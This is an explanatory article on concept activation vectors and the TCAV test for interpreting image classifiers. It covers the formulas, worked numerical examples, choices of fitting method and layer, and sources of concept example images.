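# Concept activation vectors: explaining a neural network with concept examples drawn separately from its task data

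## What a concept test asks and what data it needs

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a trained neural network that stands for an idea people can name, such as "striped". Analysts use CAVs to test whether such an idea affects the network's answers. In the standard example, they test whether a network that sorts photographs into classes uses stripes to recognise zebras. The test works even if nobody labelled stripes during training. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced CAVs and the test, which they named Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li counts any abstraction as a concept, whether a colour, an object or an idea.

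### Why a heatmap leaves the question open

A saliency map, the more familiar way to explain an image classifier, is a heatmap laid over one photograph that marks the pixels with the most influence on the answer. On a photograph of a zebra, the map may highlight the animal's flank, but the network could be responding to the stripes, the black and white colouring or the horse-like outline. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and describes the same limit, that the maps show which parts of an image mattered but not what the network does with them.

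A second difficulty is that the question concerns zebras as a class, but each saliency map covers only one picture. As Kim and colleagues point out, anyone who wants a conclusion about the class has to go through the maps by eye. The user also can't choose which concept a map picks up. In their example, the ears are brighter in one cat photograph's map than in another's, but this doesn't measure how much ears matter to the class "cat". *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, warns that people who notice the highlighted features do not necessarily get better at predicting the network's answers. It recommends adding a measure for the whole class, such as the importance of stripes to "zebra".

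Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read saliency maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how reliable the captions were. They tested each network on photographs without captions to estimate whether it relied on the photograph or the caption. They showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 people, who rated how much the photograph and the caption each mattered. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

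The people proposing the alternative ran that experiment themselves, using one artificial task and two kinds of saliency map. Müller's wider review found that saliency maps helped people in some tasks but often had no effect or even made performance worse. The objection about classes does not depend on the experiment, however. Even if every map were perfectly readable, someone would still have to work out what they show together about the zebra class as a whole.

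### The parts of a network that the test uses

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives and passes the results on. In a worked example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, one unit of a layer (a neuron) combines three inputs with three weights to get −2.0, applies a fixed function called the sigmoid, and passes on the result, about 0.12. The numbers a layer produces for an image are that image's activations. A layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Any chosen layer therefore represents each photograph as a point and a set of photographs as a cloud of points.

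The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. TCAV uses the logit of the class under study.

The gradient of the zebra logit lists how fast the logit rises or falls when each number feeding into it increases slightly. Many saliency maps use a gradient with respect to the pixels, while TCAV uses one with respect to the activations of a layer inside the network. The analyst can then calculate how fast the logit changes along any direction in that layer.

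To find the direction, the analyst fits a linear classifier, a rule that divides points into two groups with a flat boundary. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Here, one group represents pictures with the concept and the other represents pictures to compare them with. The CAV is the arrow at right angles to the boundary that points towards the concept group.

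TCAV runs after training and leaves the network unchanged, so it is a post-hoc explanation in the sense used in the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023). It requires access to the network's activations and gradients, which someone who can only submit images and see the outputs doesn't have.

### What each set of images is for

A test needs a trained network and three sets of images. The list also includes the network's training data, mainly because it is easy to confuse with the other sets.

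| Ingredient | In the zebra test | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | An image classifier with a "zebra" class | Supplies the activations and the zebra logit |
| Training data | The labelled photographs behind that classifier | Shaped the network beforehand; the test itself does not require it |
| Concept examples | Pictures of striped things | Locate "striped" among the activations |
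| Comparison examples | Random pictures | Give the concept examples something to differ from |
| Task examples | Photographs of zebras | Reveal how the zebra logit responds to the direction |

The calculation has two stages, and no image has to appear in both. First the analyst runs the concept examples and comparison examples through the network as far as the chosen layer, records their activations and fits the linear classifier that yields the CAV. This stage does not involve the zebra class, so the same "striped" CAV would work equally well in a test on tigers.

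For each task example, here a zebra photograph, the analyst then computes how fast the zebra logit would change if the photograph's activations moved slightly along the CAV. This rate is the photograph's concept sensitivity. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs whose concept sensitivity is positive.

The two stages therefore need different labels. People have to decide which pictures count as striped and which photographs show zebras, but they don't have to mark the stripes in the zebra photographs or assign the striped pictures to one of the network's classes. The two sets of pictures can also come from different sources. Kim and colleagues tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers, and none of these concepts was among the networks' class labels. The concept images came from published research collections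 or from an image search engine. For the class "dumbbell", they gathered just 30 pictures per concept from the search engine. "Arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried, which agreed with an earlier finding that a picture synthesised from a network to represent a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

The concept examples and comparison examples together are usually called the *probe dataset*. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a set of recommendations for using CAVs, defines the comparison examples as random draws from in-distribution images, meaning images like those the network normally handles. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe that the probe dataset is typically not the training dataset, and that researchers have chosen it based almost entirely on which collections have concept labels.

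The two stages also measure different things, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV*. The linear classifier's accuracy in telling the two sets apart indicates whether the network encodes the concept at all, and the concept sensitivities indicate whether the prediction uses it. For example, a layer might separate striped pictures from unstriped ones perfectly even if the later layers recognise zebras by their outline. Lee and colleagues report that methods that stop after the first stage are known to be criticised for this problem, because the classifier may have found a correlation between activations and concept that does not affect the network's output.

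### The assumption that joins the two stages

The second stage measures how the zebra logit changes when a zebra photograph's activations move slightly in the direction that leads from random pictures to striped ones. The analyst usually wants to make the broader claim that stripes on the animal push the network towards "zebra". When the concept examples are drawn separately, this claim depends on the transfer assumption, which is that **the direction learned from the concept examples is also the direction along which the concept varies in the task examples.**

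Part of the assumption is that "striped" means the same property in both sets of images, which is seldom in doubt for stripes. The rest is about the network, and agreeing on the word's meaning does not guarantee it. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) make this distinction formally in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, for a related family of methods that also learn concept directions on one collection and apply them to another. They suppose that an identical image would have the same chance of showing the concept in either collection, and that the collections differ only in which images they contain, which statisticians call covariate shift. Even under these favorable conditions, they argue, the activations of the two collections can differ so much that a direction learned on the first fails on the second.

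Suppose the concept examples are close-ups of striped fabric and the comparison examples are ordinary photographs. A linear classifier can separate the two sets partly because the fabric fills the frame and leaves no background, and the resulting CAV then points partly towards "flat close-up". Or the network may produce one pattern of activations for fine, straight, coloured stripes and another for the broad, curved bands on a zebra. In both cases, the CAV fails to capture the stripes that matter for the task, even though everyone agrees on which pictures are striped.

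The test cannot detect this, because a linear classifier always produces a direction and the zebra logit always has some rate of change along it. How often the assumption fails in practice has to be measured. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two probe datasets and concluded that concept explanations hold only for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. If they are right, the choice of concept examples is much more restricted than the calculation alone would require.

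### Where the method came from

The first stage predates TCAV. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer's activations to predict the network's own classes. They compared a probe to a thermometer because it takes a reading without affecting the network. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they list, so the classes became steadily easier to separate with a flat boundary. Alain and Bengio also briefly noted that a probe could use different labels and images from a different domain. They did not pursue the idea in that paper, but CAVs depend on it.

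Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from the concepts instead. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit in a layer, they checked whether the image regions where it responded most strongly overlapped with the regions that carried a given label. This gave many units a readable name, but the names could only come from Broden's list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept outside the list scores poorly. The method was also limited because it tested units individually. Lee and colleagues describe follow-up work in which a weighted combination of units represented a concept better than one unit alone.

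Kim and colleagues wanted users to be able to define a concept with new data, not only with the labels or images used in training. They took the linear classifier from the work on probes, let its direction span all the units of a layer, and added the second stage, which measures how a class output responds. They also credit Nicholas Carlini's work on fitting linear classifiers for concepts outside a network's label set as one of their motivations.

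TCAV is now one of many concept-based methods. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by whether the concepts take part in the prediction or are used to analyse a finished network, and by whether people specify the concepts or an algorithm discovers them. TCAV analyses a finished network using concepts that people specify. Such concepts generally require extra annotated data, according to the survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023). Concept bottleneck models need concept labels on the training images themselves, because the network first predicts the concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports training them on knee X-rays and bird photographs.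 The method in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) needs no concept examples from the user, since it cuts the images of a class into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts. The paper presents this as a remedy for TCAV's dependence on someone thinking of the right concept to test.

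## Computing a concept direction and a score

To run a concept test, the analyst picks a layer l of the trained network and a class k, such as "zebra". The layer splits the network into a function a(x), which computes the layer's activations for an image x, and a function h(a), which computes the logit of class k from those activations. The calculation uses only these two functions and the three sets of images.

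### From activations to a score

The first step is to record a(x) for each concept example and comparison example. In a convolutional layer, the activations form a grid with several channels at every position, and Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one list of width × height × channels numbers. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues point out in *FastCAV* (2025) that each image has 100,352 activations after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Their experiments used 60 concept examples at a time.

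Next comes the linear classifier. It consists of a list of weights v, one per activation, and an offset b, chosen so that as far as possible

v · a(x) + b > 0 for concept examples, and v · a(x) + b < 0 for comparison examples.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The weights v are perpendicular to the boundary, so v scaled to length 1 is the CAV. *Explaining Explainability* gives 80% to 95% as the boundary's usual accuracy. The analyst should measure accuracy on images not used in the fitting, because in 100,352 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets of 60 images.

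As a formula, the concept sensitivity of a task example is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here ∇h is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations. Software computes the second form. The gradients do not depend on the concept, so an analyst who tests 20 concepts in the same layer needs to compute them only once.

The last step is to count:

TCAV score = (number of task examples with S(x) > 0) / (number of task examples)

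### A two-neuron example

In a layer with only two neurons, every image becomes a point (a₁, a₂). The simplest way to get a CAV is to subtract the average of the comparison examples from the average of the concept examples and scale the result to length 1. If the concept examples average (4, 1) and the comparison examples average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 0) and the CAV is v = (1, 0). The concept then corresponds to more activity in the first neuron and no change in the second.

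Suppose the rest of the network computes the class output h = 2a₁ − 0.5a₁² + a₂. Its gradient is (2 − a₁, 1), and the sensitivity is (2 − a₁) × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 − a₁. Four task examples give these results:

| a₁ | Gradient | S | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2.5 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | No |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

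The last example differs from the others because this class output rises with a₁ only until a₁ reaches 2, then falls. The curve also shows that a sensitivity describes only the effect of small changes. The task example at a₁ = 1 has a sensitivity of 1, so a small step towards the concept raises its output, but moving it all the way to the concept examples' average, a₁ = 4, would lower its output by 1.5. A high score is therefore evidence about the effect of adding slightly more of the concept to images already in the class, not about the effect of making the concept as strong as it is in the concept examples.

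The squared term is also why the four examples' sensitivities differ. Without it, the gradient would be (2, 1) everywhere, every sensitivity would be 2 and the score would be 1. Some layers in real networks behave the same way. *Explaining Explainability* notes that if nothing non-linear follows a layer, all inputs share one gradient and the score for a single CAV is always 0 or 1.

### What counting signs leaves out

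Sensitivities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and −100 would produce the same score as the example, 0.75, even though the logit barely responds in three cases and falls steeply in the fourth. The score measures how consistent the direction of the effect is across the class, so a concept with a score of 0.9 may matter less to the output than one with 0.7. A score near 0.5 can mean that the concept has almost no effect, or that it has strong effects that raise the logit for half the images and lower it for the other half.

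Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their score uses only the sign of each sensitivity and that a measure could also use its size, but they valued the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to interpret for a whole class. However, when a sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) found that the score can stay unstable for this reason even after the CAV has stabilized. Schnoor and colleagues likewise call the all-or-nothing count overconfident.

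The analyst has already computed the sensitivities, so reporting their average and spread next to the score takes almost no extra work. The sizes of the sensitivities can be compared between concepts tested in the same layer but not between layers, because a step of length 1 is a relatively larger change in a layer with smaller activations.

### Ways of fitting the direction

The worked example used a difference of means, but the original TCAV software fits a support vector machine (SVM) by default, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. Four methods are common:

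| Method | How it finds the CAV | Needs tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable | Yes, a penalty on large weights |
| Support vector machine | Finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets | Yes, the same kind of penalty |
| Difference of means | Subtracts the comparison average from the concept average | No |
| Pattern-based CAV | Fits each activation as a straight-line function of the label and collects the slopes | No |

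The last two give the same direction in an ordinary concept test. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2025), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, who introduced pattern-based CAVs, prove that with yes-or-no labels the slopes equal the difference of means. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the examples from the concept average. That overall average lies on the line between the two group averages, so the direction is again the same. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for directions of this kind, lists FastCAV and pattern-based CAVs as separate methods, but both give the same TCAV score, so the real choice is between a difference of means and the weights of a classifier.

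### Why classifier weights can point away from the concept

A classifier's weights are fitted to separate two sets of examples, and the best separation may use activations unrelated to the concept. This happens in the two-neuron layer if brighter photographs raise both activations by the same amount, whether or not they show the concept. The averages are still (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference of means still gives the direction (1, 0). But individual photographs now vary widely in brightness, so a₁ alone doesn't reliably separate the two sets. The difference a₁ − a₂ works much better because the subtraction cancels the brightness, giving 3 for every concept example and 0 for every comparison example.

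A good classifier will therefore have weights close to (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. This direction works very well as a detector but is misleading as a CAV, because the negative weight on the second neuron only removes brightness, yet the sensitivity formula treats a fall in a₂ as part of the concept. The sensitivity becomes 0.71 × (1 − a₁), which gives 0.35, 0, −0.35 and −1.06 for the four task examples. Only one of these is positive, so the score drops from 0.75 to 0.25 with the same network and images, and the concept's apparent influence changes from positive to negative.

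Pahde and colleagues work out the general case. They take the distinction from brain imaging, where researchers separate a *filter*, the weights that best extract a signal, from a *pattern*, the way the signal shows up in the measurements. In their two-neuron setting, the concept raises only the first neuron. Each neuron has independent noise with variance σ², and both share further noise along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Among weight vectors that respond equally to the concept, the one with the least noise is proportional to

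(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

Logistic regression and SVMs tend to return this vector rather than the true direction, (1, 0). When τ = 45° and there is little independent noise, the vector is almost exactly (1, −1), as in the brightness example. The tilt disappears only when the shared noise is parallel or perpendicular to the concept direction.

Scale causes a separate problem for logistic regression. If one neuron's activations become 1,000 times larger, so does the concept's effect on that neuron, but logistic regression without a penalty makes the neuron's weight 1,000 times smaller. The difference of means correctly grows with the activations. Rescaling all activations to a common range before fitting reduces the error, though Pahde and colleagues observe that people who fit CAVs often skip this step.

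They also measured the effect on the test itself in a two-dimensional experiment. A linear model with weights (1, −1) separated two classes, and the concept lay along (1, 1). These directions are at right angles, so the concept had no influence on the output and its sensitivity should be zero. The pattern-based CAV gave zero at every noise angle, while the sensitivity from an SVM rose and fell with the angle. Because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, even a slight tilt in a single CAV is enough to move its score to 0 or 1.

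To test CAVs on deeper networks, Pahde and colleagues generated images with FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from interchangeable parts. They made ten classes, each with one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape. All the other parts varied at random, so they knew that a network could recognise a class only by its defining part. They trained three common architectures and measured how far the score for that part was from 0.5, where the largest possible distance is also 0.5. Averaged over the ten classes, pattern-based CAVs reached this maximum distance on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while CAVs from logistic regression, SVMs and two other linear models had smaller distances on both. On ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

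The distance from 0.5 ignores the sign, so it would count a score of 0, the worst possible error for a defining part, as a perfect result. Maps of the sensitivities help to reveal such errors. On VGG16, the SVM's CAV for a wing was so noisy elsewhere in the image that the overall sensitivity was negative, while the pattern-based CAV gave a positive sensitivity located on the wing. The same team also compared CAVs with the actual change in activations when they added a concept to an image, such as a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to that change than the SVM's in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, although the SVM's were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

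### How much the fitting method matters in practice

Schmalwasser and colleagues, by contrast, found that FastCAV and SVMs gave similar results on large image classifiers. They used concepts from Broden and random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers. On the seven networks where both methods finished, the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Their accuracies were also close, at 0.89 and 0.87 on ResNet-50. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged". "Striped" may rank high because of blades of grass in the photographs.

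The paper's theory helps reconcile these results with those of Pahde and colleagues. Fisher's discriminant, a classical linear classifier, has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r), where μ_c and μ_r are the two averages and Σ describes how the activations vary together within each set. If all activations vary equally and independently, Σ drops out and only the difference of means remains. Under further conditions, an SVM gives the same direction. Brightness that raises two neurons together breaks the assumption of independence. The agreement in practice is also looser than cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.90 suggest, since they correspond to angles of about 36° to 26°. An angle that large can easily change the sign of a task example's sensitivity when the sensitivity is near zero.

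The direction also depends on how strongly the classifier penalizes large weights. According to *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a theoretical study of these methods, ridge regression, a linear classifier with such a penalty, performs much like FastCAV and pattern-based CAVs once the penalty is large enough. Two analysts who both report using "a linear classifier" may therefore have used quite different directions.

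The difference of means is faster to compute than the SVM. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 46.4 times and a maximum of 63.6 times. For EVA-02-L/14, a large image model, the time per CAV fell from about five minutes to six seconds. Speed matters because a proper test repeats the fit many times with fresh random images. The difference of means also gives a direction that varies less between these repetitions. Wenkmann and Garreau found that it produced the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing.

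A difference of means is weaker at detecting whether a concept is present. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of language models, compared methods on examples not used for fitting. Logistic regression ranked every positive example above every negative one in 67% of cases, against 17% for a difference of means. The failures were concentrated in a few concepts, including causation and the severity of a threat, for which a linear classifier could recover information from the layer that a difference of means missed. Pahde and colleagues agree that a classifier may be better for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

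These findings suggest using the accuracy of a tuned classifier to judge whether the layer encodes the concept, and the difference of means to compute sensitivities. If the classifier's direction and the difference of means produce scores on opposite sides of 0.5, the analyst should report that the result depends on how the direction was fitted. Neither method can separate the concept from a feature that always accompanies it in the images, such as the missing background in close-ups of striped fabric, so separating them requires different images.

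### Concepts that no single direction captures

All four methods assume that the concept lies in one direction from the comparison examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that training does not particularly favor this arrangement, because the network learns to separate classes without concept labels. Their example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last step separates the classes with flat boundaries, so the layer before it must keep the four animals apart, but there need not be a flat boundary that separates the striped animals from the others.

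Suppose a layer's activations place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but not tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The striped and unstriped animals also have the same mean, (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. The activations still distinguish striped animals from unstriped ones, since each group forms two clusters of its own.

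Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They define a kernel κ(a, a′), a function that is large when two sets of activations are close together, and compute a density at each point:

ρ(a) = average of κ over the concept examples − average of κ over the comparison examples

The density is positive where concept examples are more common nearby. In practice, an SVM with the same kernel fits a curved boundary around these areas, and the concept activation region is the space inside it. The corresponding score, TCAR, is the share of task examples whose activations fall inside the region.

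They tested both approaches on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, with 200 concept examples and 200 comparison examples per concept. The regions classified held-out examples more accurately than a linear classifier, especially in the deeper layers. They then checked the scores against human labels, by correlating each score with the proportion of the class that really showed the concept:

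| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Some TCAV results were clearly odd, such as a link between American crows and yellow wings. But the comparison favours TCAR, because its score is the share of examples inside a region, which naturally estimates how common the concept is, whereas TCAV measures how the output responds to a change. If a network recognised crows by their beaks and ignored their black wings, a low TCAV score for "black wings" would be correct even though every crow has them.

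TCAR extends the first stage of the test but leaves out the second. Its formula contains no gradient and does not use the class output, so it cannot show whether the prediction depends on the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar also drew their concept examples from each network's own training data, so their results do not show how well a region fits task examples from another source. Regions take longer to compute than CAVs, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time grows with the square of the number of random examples for regions but linearly for CAVs.

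A region is most useful when a linear classifier does badly on a concept that people recognise easily. If a curved boundary then succeeds, the layer does encode the concept, and the linear classifier failed because it assumed a single direction.

### When two layers give the same answer

A CAV belongs to one layer, while the analyst usually wants a conclusion about the whole network. *Explaining Explainability* works out when the choice of layer would make no difference. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations of an earlier layer into those of a later one, and let v₁ and v₂ be the CAVs in the two layers. They have the same effect if, for all activations a,

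f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

Rearranged, v₂ = f(a + v₁) − f(a), and the right-hand side must come out the same whatever a is. This is possible only if the slope of f at a + v₁ equals its slope at a, so the slope has to repeat every time the activations move by v₁. For a smooth f, it follows that

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,

where g is a function that repeats itself with period v₁, M is a non-zero matrix and b is a constant. A purely linear f meets the condition, with v₂ = Mv₁. Otherwise, the network would need a repeating component whose period happened to match the CAV, which the paper considers unlikely.

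The condition fails for the ReLU, the most common non-linear function in image classifiers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, adding 1 to −0.5 raises it from 0 to 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 does not change it. The same change in the earlier layer can therefore have different effects on different images, and no fixed v₂ can match all of them.

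In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the researchers shifted activations along "striped" CAVs in successive layers and measured the mismatch between layers. The CAVs matched each other better than random directions did, but even optimising v₂ to reduce the mismatch did not eliminate it. The researchers suggest that each layer represents a different part of the concept. Pictures synthesised to match the "car" CAVs are consistent with this, showing box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

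The mathematical condition requires identical effects for all possible activations. This is much stricter than a TCAV score requires, because two scores can agree as long as most sensitivities have the same sign. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often layers actually contradict each other.

### How often layers disagree

The experiments used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which every image contains four objects with a chosen shape, colour and texture. For a class of images with solid red squares, the measured influence of the concept "cross" was positive in one layer (layers.3) and negative in the next (layers.4). Classifier accuracy did not reveal this inconsistency, as it was above 93% for shapes in every layer tested. Results for "striped" in the ResNet-50 also varied by layer. Its measured influence on "tiger" and "leopard" was positive in the penultimate layer tested,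 but earlier layers showed no sensitivity, although the classifiers were more than 96% accurate throughout.

To measure how common this is, *Explaining Explainability* defines a consistency score. Let p be the share of layers in which the TCAV score lies above its baseline, the average score of random CAVs, which is usually close to 0.5. Then

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|.

It equals 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

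| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Going by the means, 92% to 93% of layers were on the majority side on average. This is reassuring for a large survey of concepts, but less so for someone who tests one concept in one layer. In the ImageNet experiment, about one pair in seven had a split at least as bad as six to two. The ImageNet figures come from only six classes and 16 concepts in one network, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

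*GCAV* (2025) proposes to remove the disagreement between layers by aligning their CAVs and fusing them into one. Scores based on the fused vector varied much less between layers, but this does not show that they are right. If the layers represent different parts of a concept, fusing them may hide a difference the analyst would want to know about.

### Choosing and reporting layers

A layer is unsuitable if nothing non-linear follows it, because a single CAV can then only score 0 or 1. A layer is also unsuitable if the concept classifier does poorly there on held-out images. *Explaining Explainability* used an accuracy threshold of 90% and concentrated on layers near the output, where accuracy tended to be higher and the activations are likely to be more relevant to the prediction.

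The best depth also depends on the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked texture concepts in a ResNet-50 and found that early and middle layers were more likely to learn them than late ones. "Wave" was the easiest texture to detect in the first of the network's four blocks but only the 32nd easiest in the last, while "lined" remained among the easiest in all four. An analyst who tests a texture only near the output could miss it, and an object such as a car may not be recognisable in the early layers.

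*Explaining Explainability* therefore recommends creating CAVs in several layers. The analyst should choose the layers before seeing any scores, because with enough to pick from, they can often find one that supports the expected answer. Layers spread across the network provide a stronger check than adjacent ones, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

A test report should list every layer tried, with the classifier's accuracy, the TCAV score and its baseline for each, as well as the fitting method and any rescaling of the activations. Conflicting scores should not be averaged over layers, since 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in another average to 0.5, which would suggest that the concept has no influence. *Explaining Explainability* describes such a conflict in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The researchers tested whether a ruler in the photograph affected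 the diagnosis, and found a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in a later one. The accuracies of the CAVs in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so the researchers had no reason to trust either layer more and drew no conclusion about rulers.

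## Collecting the concept examples

A CAV's direction depends only on the images used to calculate it, not on a word such as "striped", so the concept examples define the concept by whatever they have in common. For "curly", Kim and colleagues suggest pictures of hairstyles and textures. Pictures of hairstyles alone would also share hair, faces and portrait framing, which the calculation would not distinguish from curls.

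### How shared features enter the direction

A simplified model shows how much each shared feature matters. Suppose that every visual feature j adds a fixed vector d_j to the activations of any image that has it. If a share p_j of the concept examples and a share q_j of the comparison examples have the feature, the difference of means is

μ_c − μ_r = sum over all features of (p_j − q_j) d_j

Each feature therefore counts in proportion to how much more common it is among the concept examples than among the comparison examples. Suppose all the concept examples are striped and 80% are close-ups, while 5% of the comparison examples are striped and 10% are close-ups. Stripes then have a weight of 0.95 and close-up framing 0.70. Real layers don't add features up this neatly, but their CAVs also pick up features that often appear alongside the concept. In a ResNet-50, *Explaining Explainability*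 found that the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". "Hedge" was among them because many of the hedge pictures also showed a path or road.

In this model, accidental mistakes do much less harm than consistent ones. If half the concept examples were random images, every p_j would move halfway towards q_j. All the weights would halve, and the CAV would be unchanged once scaled to length 1. An experiment in *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) supports this. The method uses a difference of means and estimates how much a concept contributes to a prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing 30 random images into 30 examples of "striped" or "steeple" raised the estimate only slightly. Thirty unstriped pictures of fabric would do more harm, because they would pull the direction towards fabric.

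### Comparing the sources

| Source | Images per concept | Cost | Control | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled collection | About 50 to 120, sometimes hundreds | Very low | Only concepts on the label list | The collection's own framing and scenes |
| Image search | 30 to 100 | Some manual sorting | Any concept with a name | Popular, posed or commercial pictures |
| Expert-labelled clinical set | Often under 100 | High | Precise definitions | Signs that occur together, standard framing |
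| Knowledge graph | From dozens to thousands | Low after setup | Choice of meaning and breadth | Subjects that volunteers photograph and tag |
| Image generator | As many as needed | Low, plus checking | Wording of the prompt | Repeated styles, artefacts, framing set by the prompt |

Broden, the usual labelled collection, combines several older ones. Its textures come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 120 images per texture. The texture usually fills most of the frame, so "striped" examples tend to be close-ups. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) also used the Flickr Material Database, which has 100 images per material and more varied lighting and scenes.

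When a collection has no label for a concept, analysts sometimes use examples from a related label. *Explaining Explainability* took its "anemone" examples from ImageNet pictures of the class "anemone fish". These pictures normally show the fish too, so they would be a poor choice for testing whether anemones help a network recognise that fish.

An image search can supply examples of almost any concept, and in the dumbbell test by Kim and colleagues, 30 results per concept were enough to identify "arms" as the most important. But search results may share features other than the concept. If a search for "arms" returned mainly muscular arms in gyms, some holding weights, the CAV would point partly towards dumbbells. The score could then be high even if arms had no effect on the network's output. An analyst can prevent this by removing every picture that shows the class being tested.

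Collecting examples of medical concepts usually takes an expert, since most people can't recognise them. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. The concepts were signs doctors use to diagnose the disease, such as tiny aneurysms and laser scars. For grade 4, the relevant signs had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, a sign more typical of grade 2 also scored fairly high, which was consistent with the network often grading mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2).

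Even when experts label the images, a set chosen for one sign of a disease may contain several others, because signs of the same disease often appear together. Clinical sets also tend to be small. The skin-lesion study in *Explaining Explainability*, for example, used 70 images per concept from an expert-labelled collection.

### Retrieval through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relationships between them, such as "a cottage is a kind of house". In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) use such graphs to collect concept examples. The user starts with a word and chooses the intended meaning. For "house", the options include a building, a television drama, a style of music and the lower chamber of the US Congress. The user then looks at sample images and can switch to a broader concept ("building") or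 a narrower one ("cottage").

Each concept has an identifier in Wikidata, the knowledge graph linked to Wikipedia. The software searches Wikimedia Commons, a free media archive, for images tagged as showing that item or one of its subtypes, then draws a random sample from the results. The search found 31,158 images of cats and 3,918 of bicycles, compared with 1,080 and 552 in Pascal VOC, a labelled collection of everyday photographs. Narrow concepts had far fewer images, such as 128 for "tow truck", and the researchers dropped subtypes with fewer than 50.

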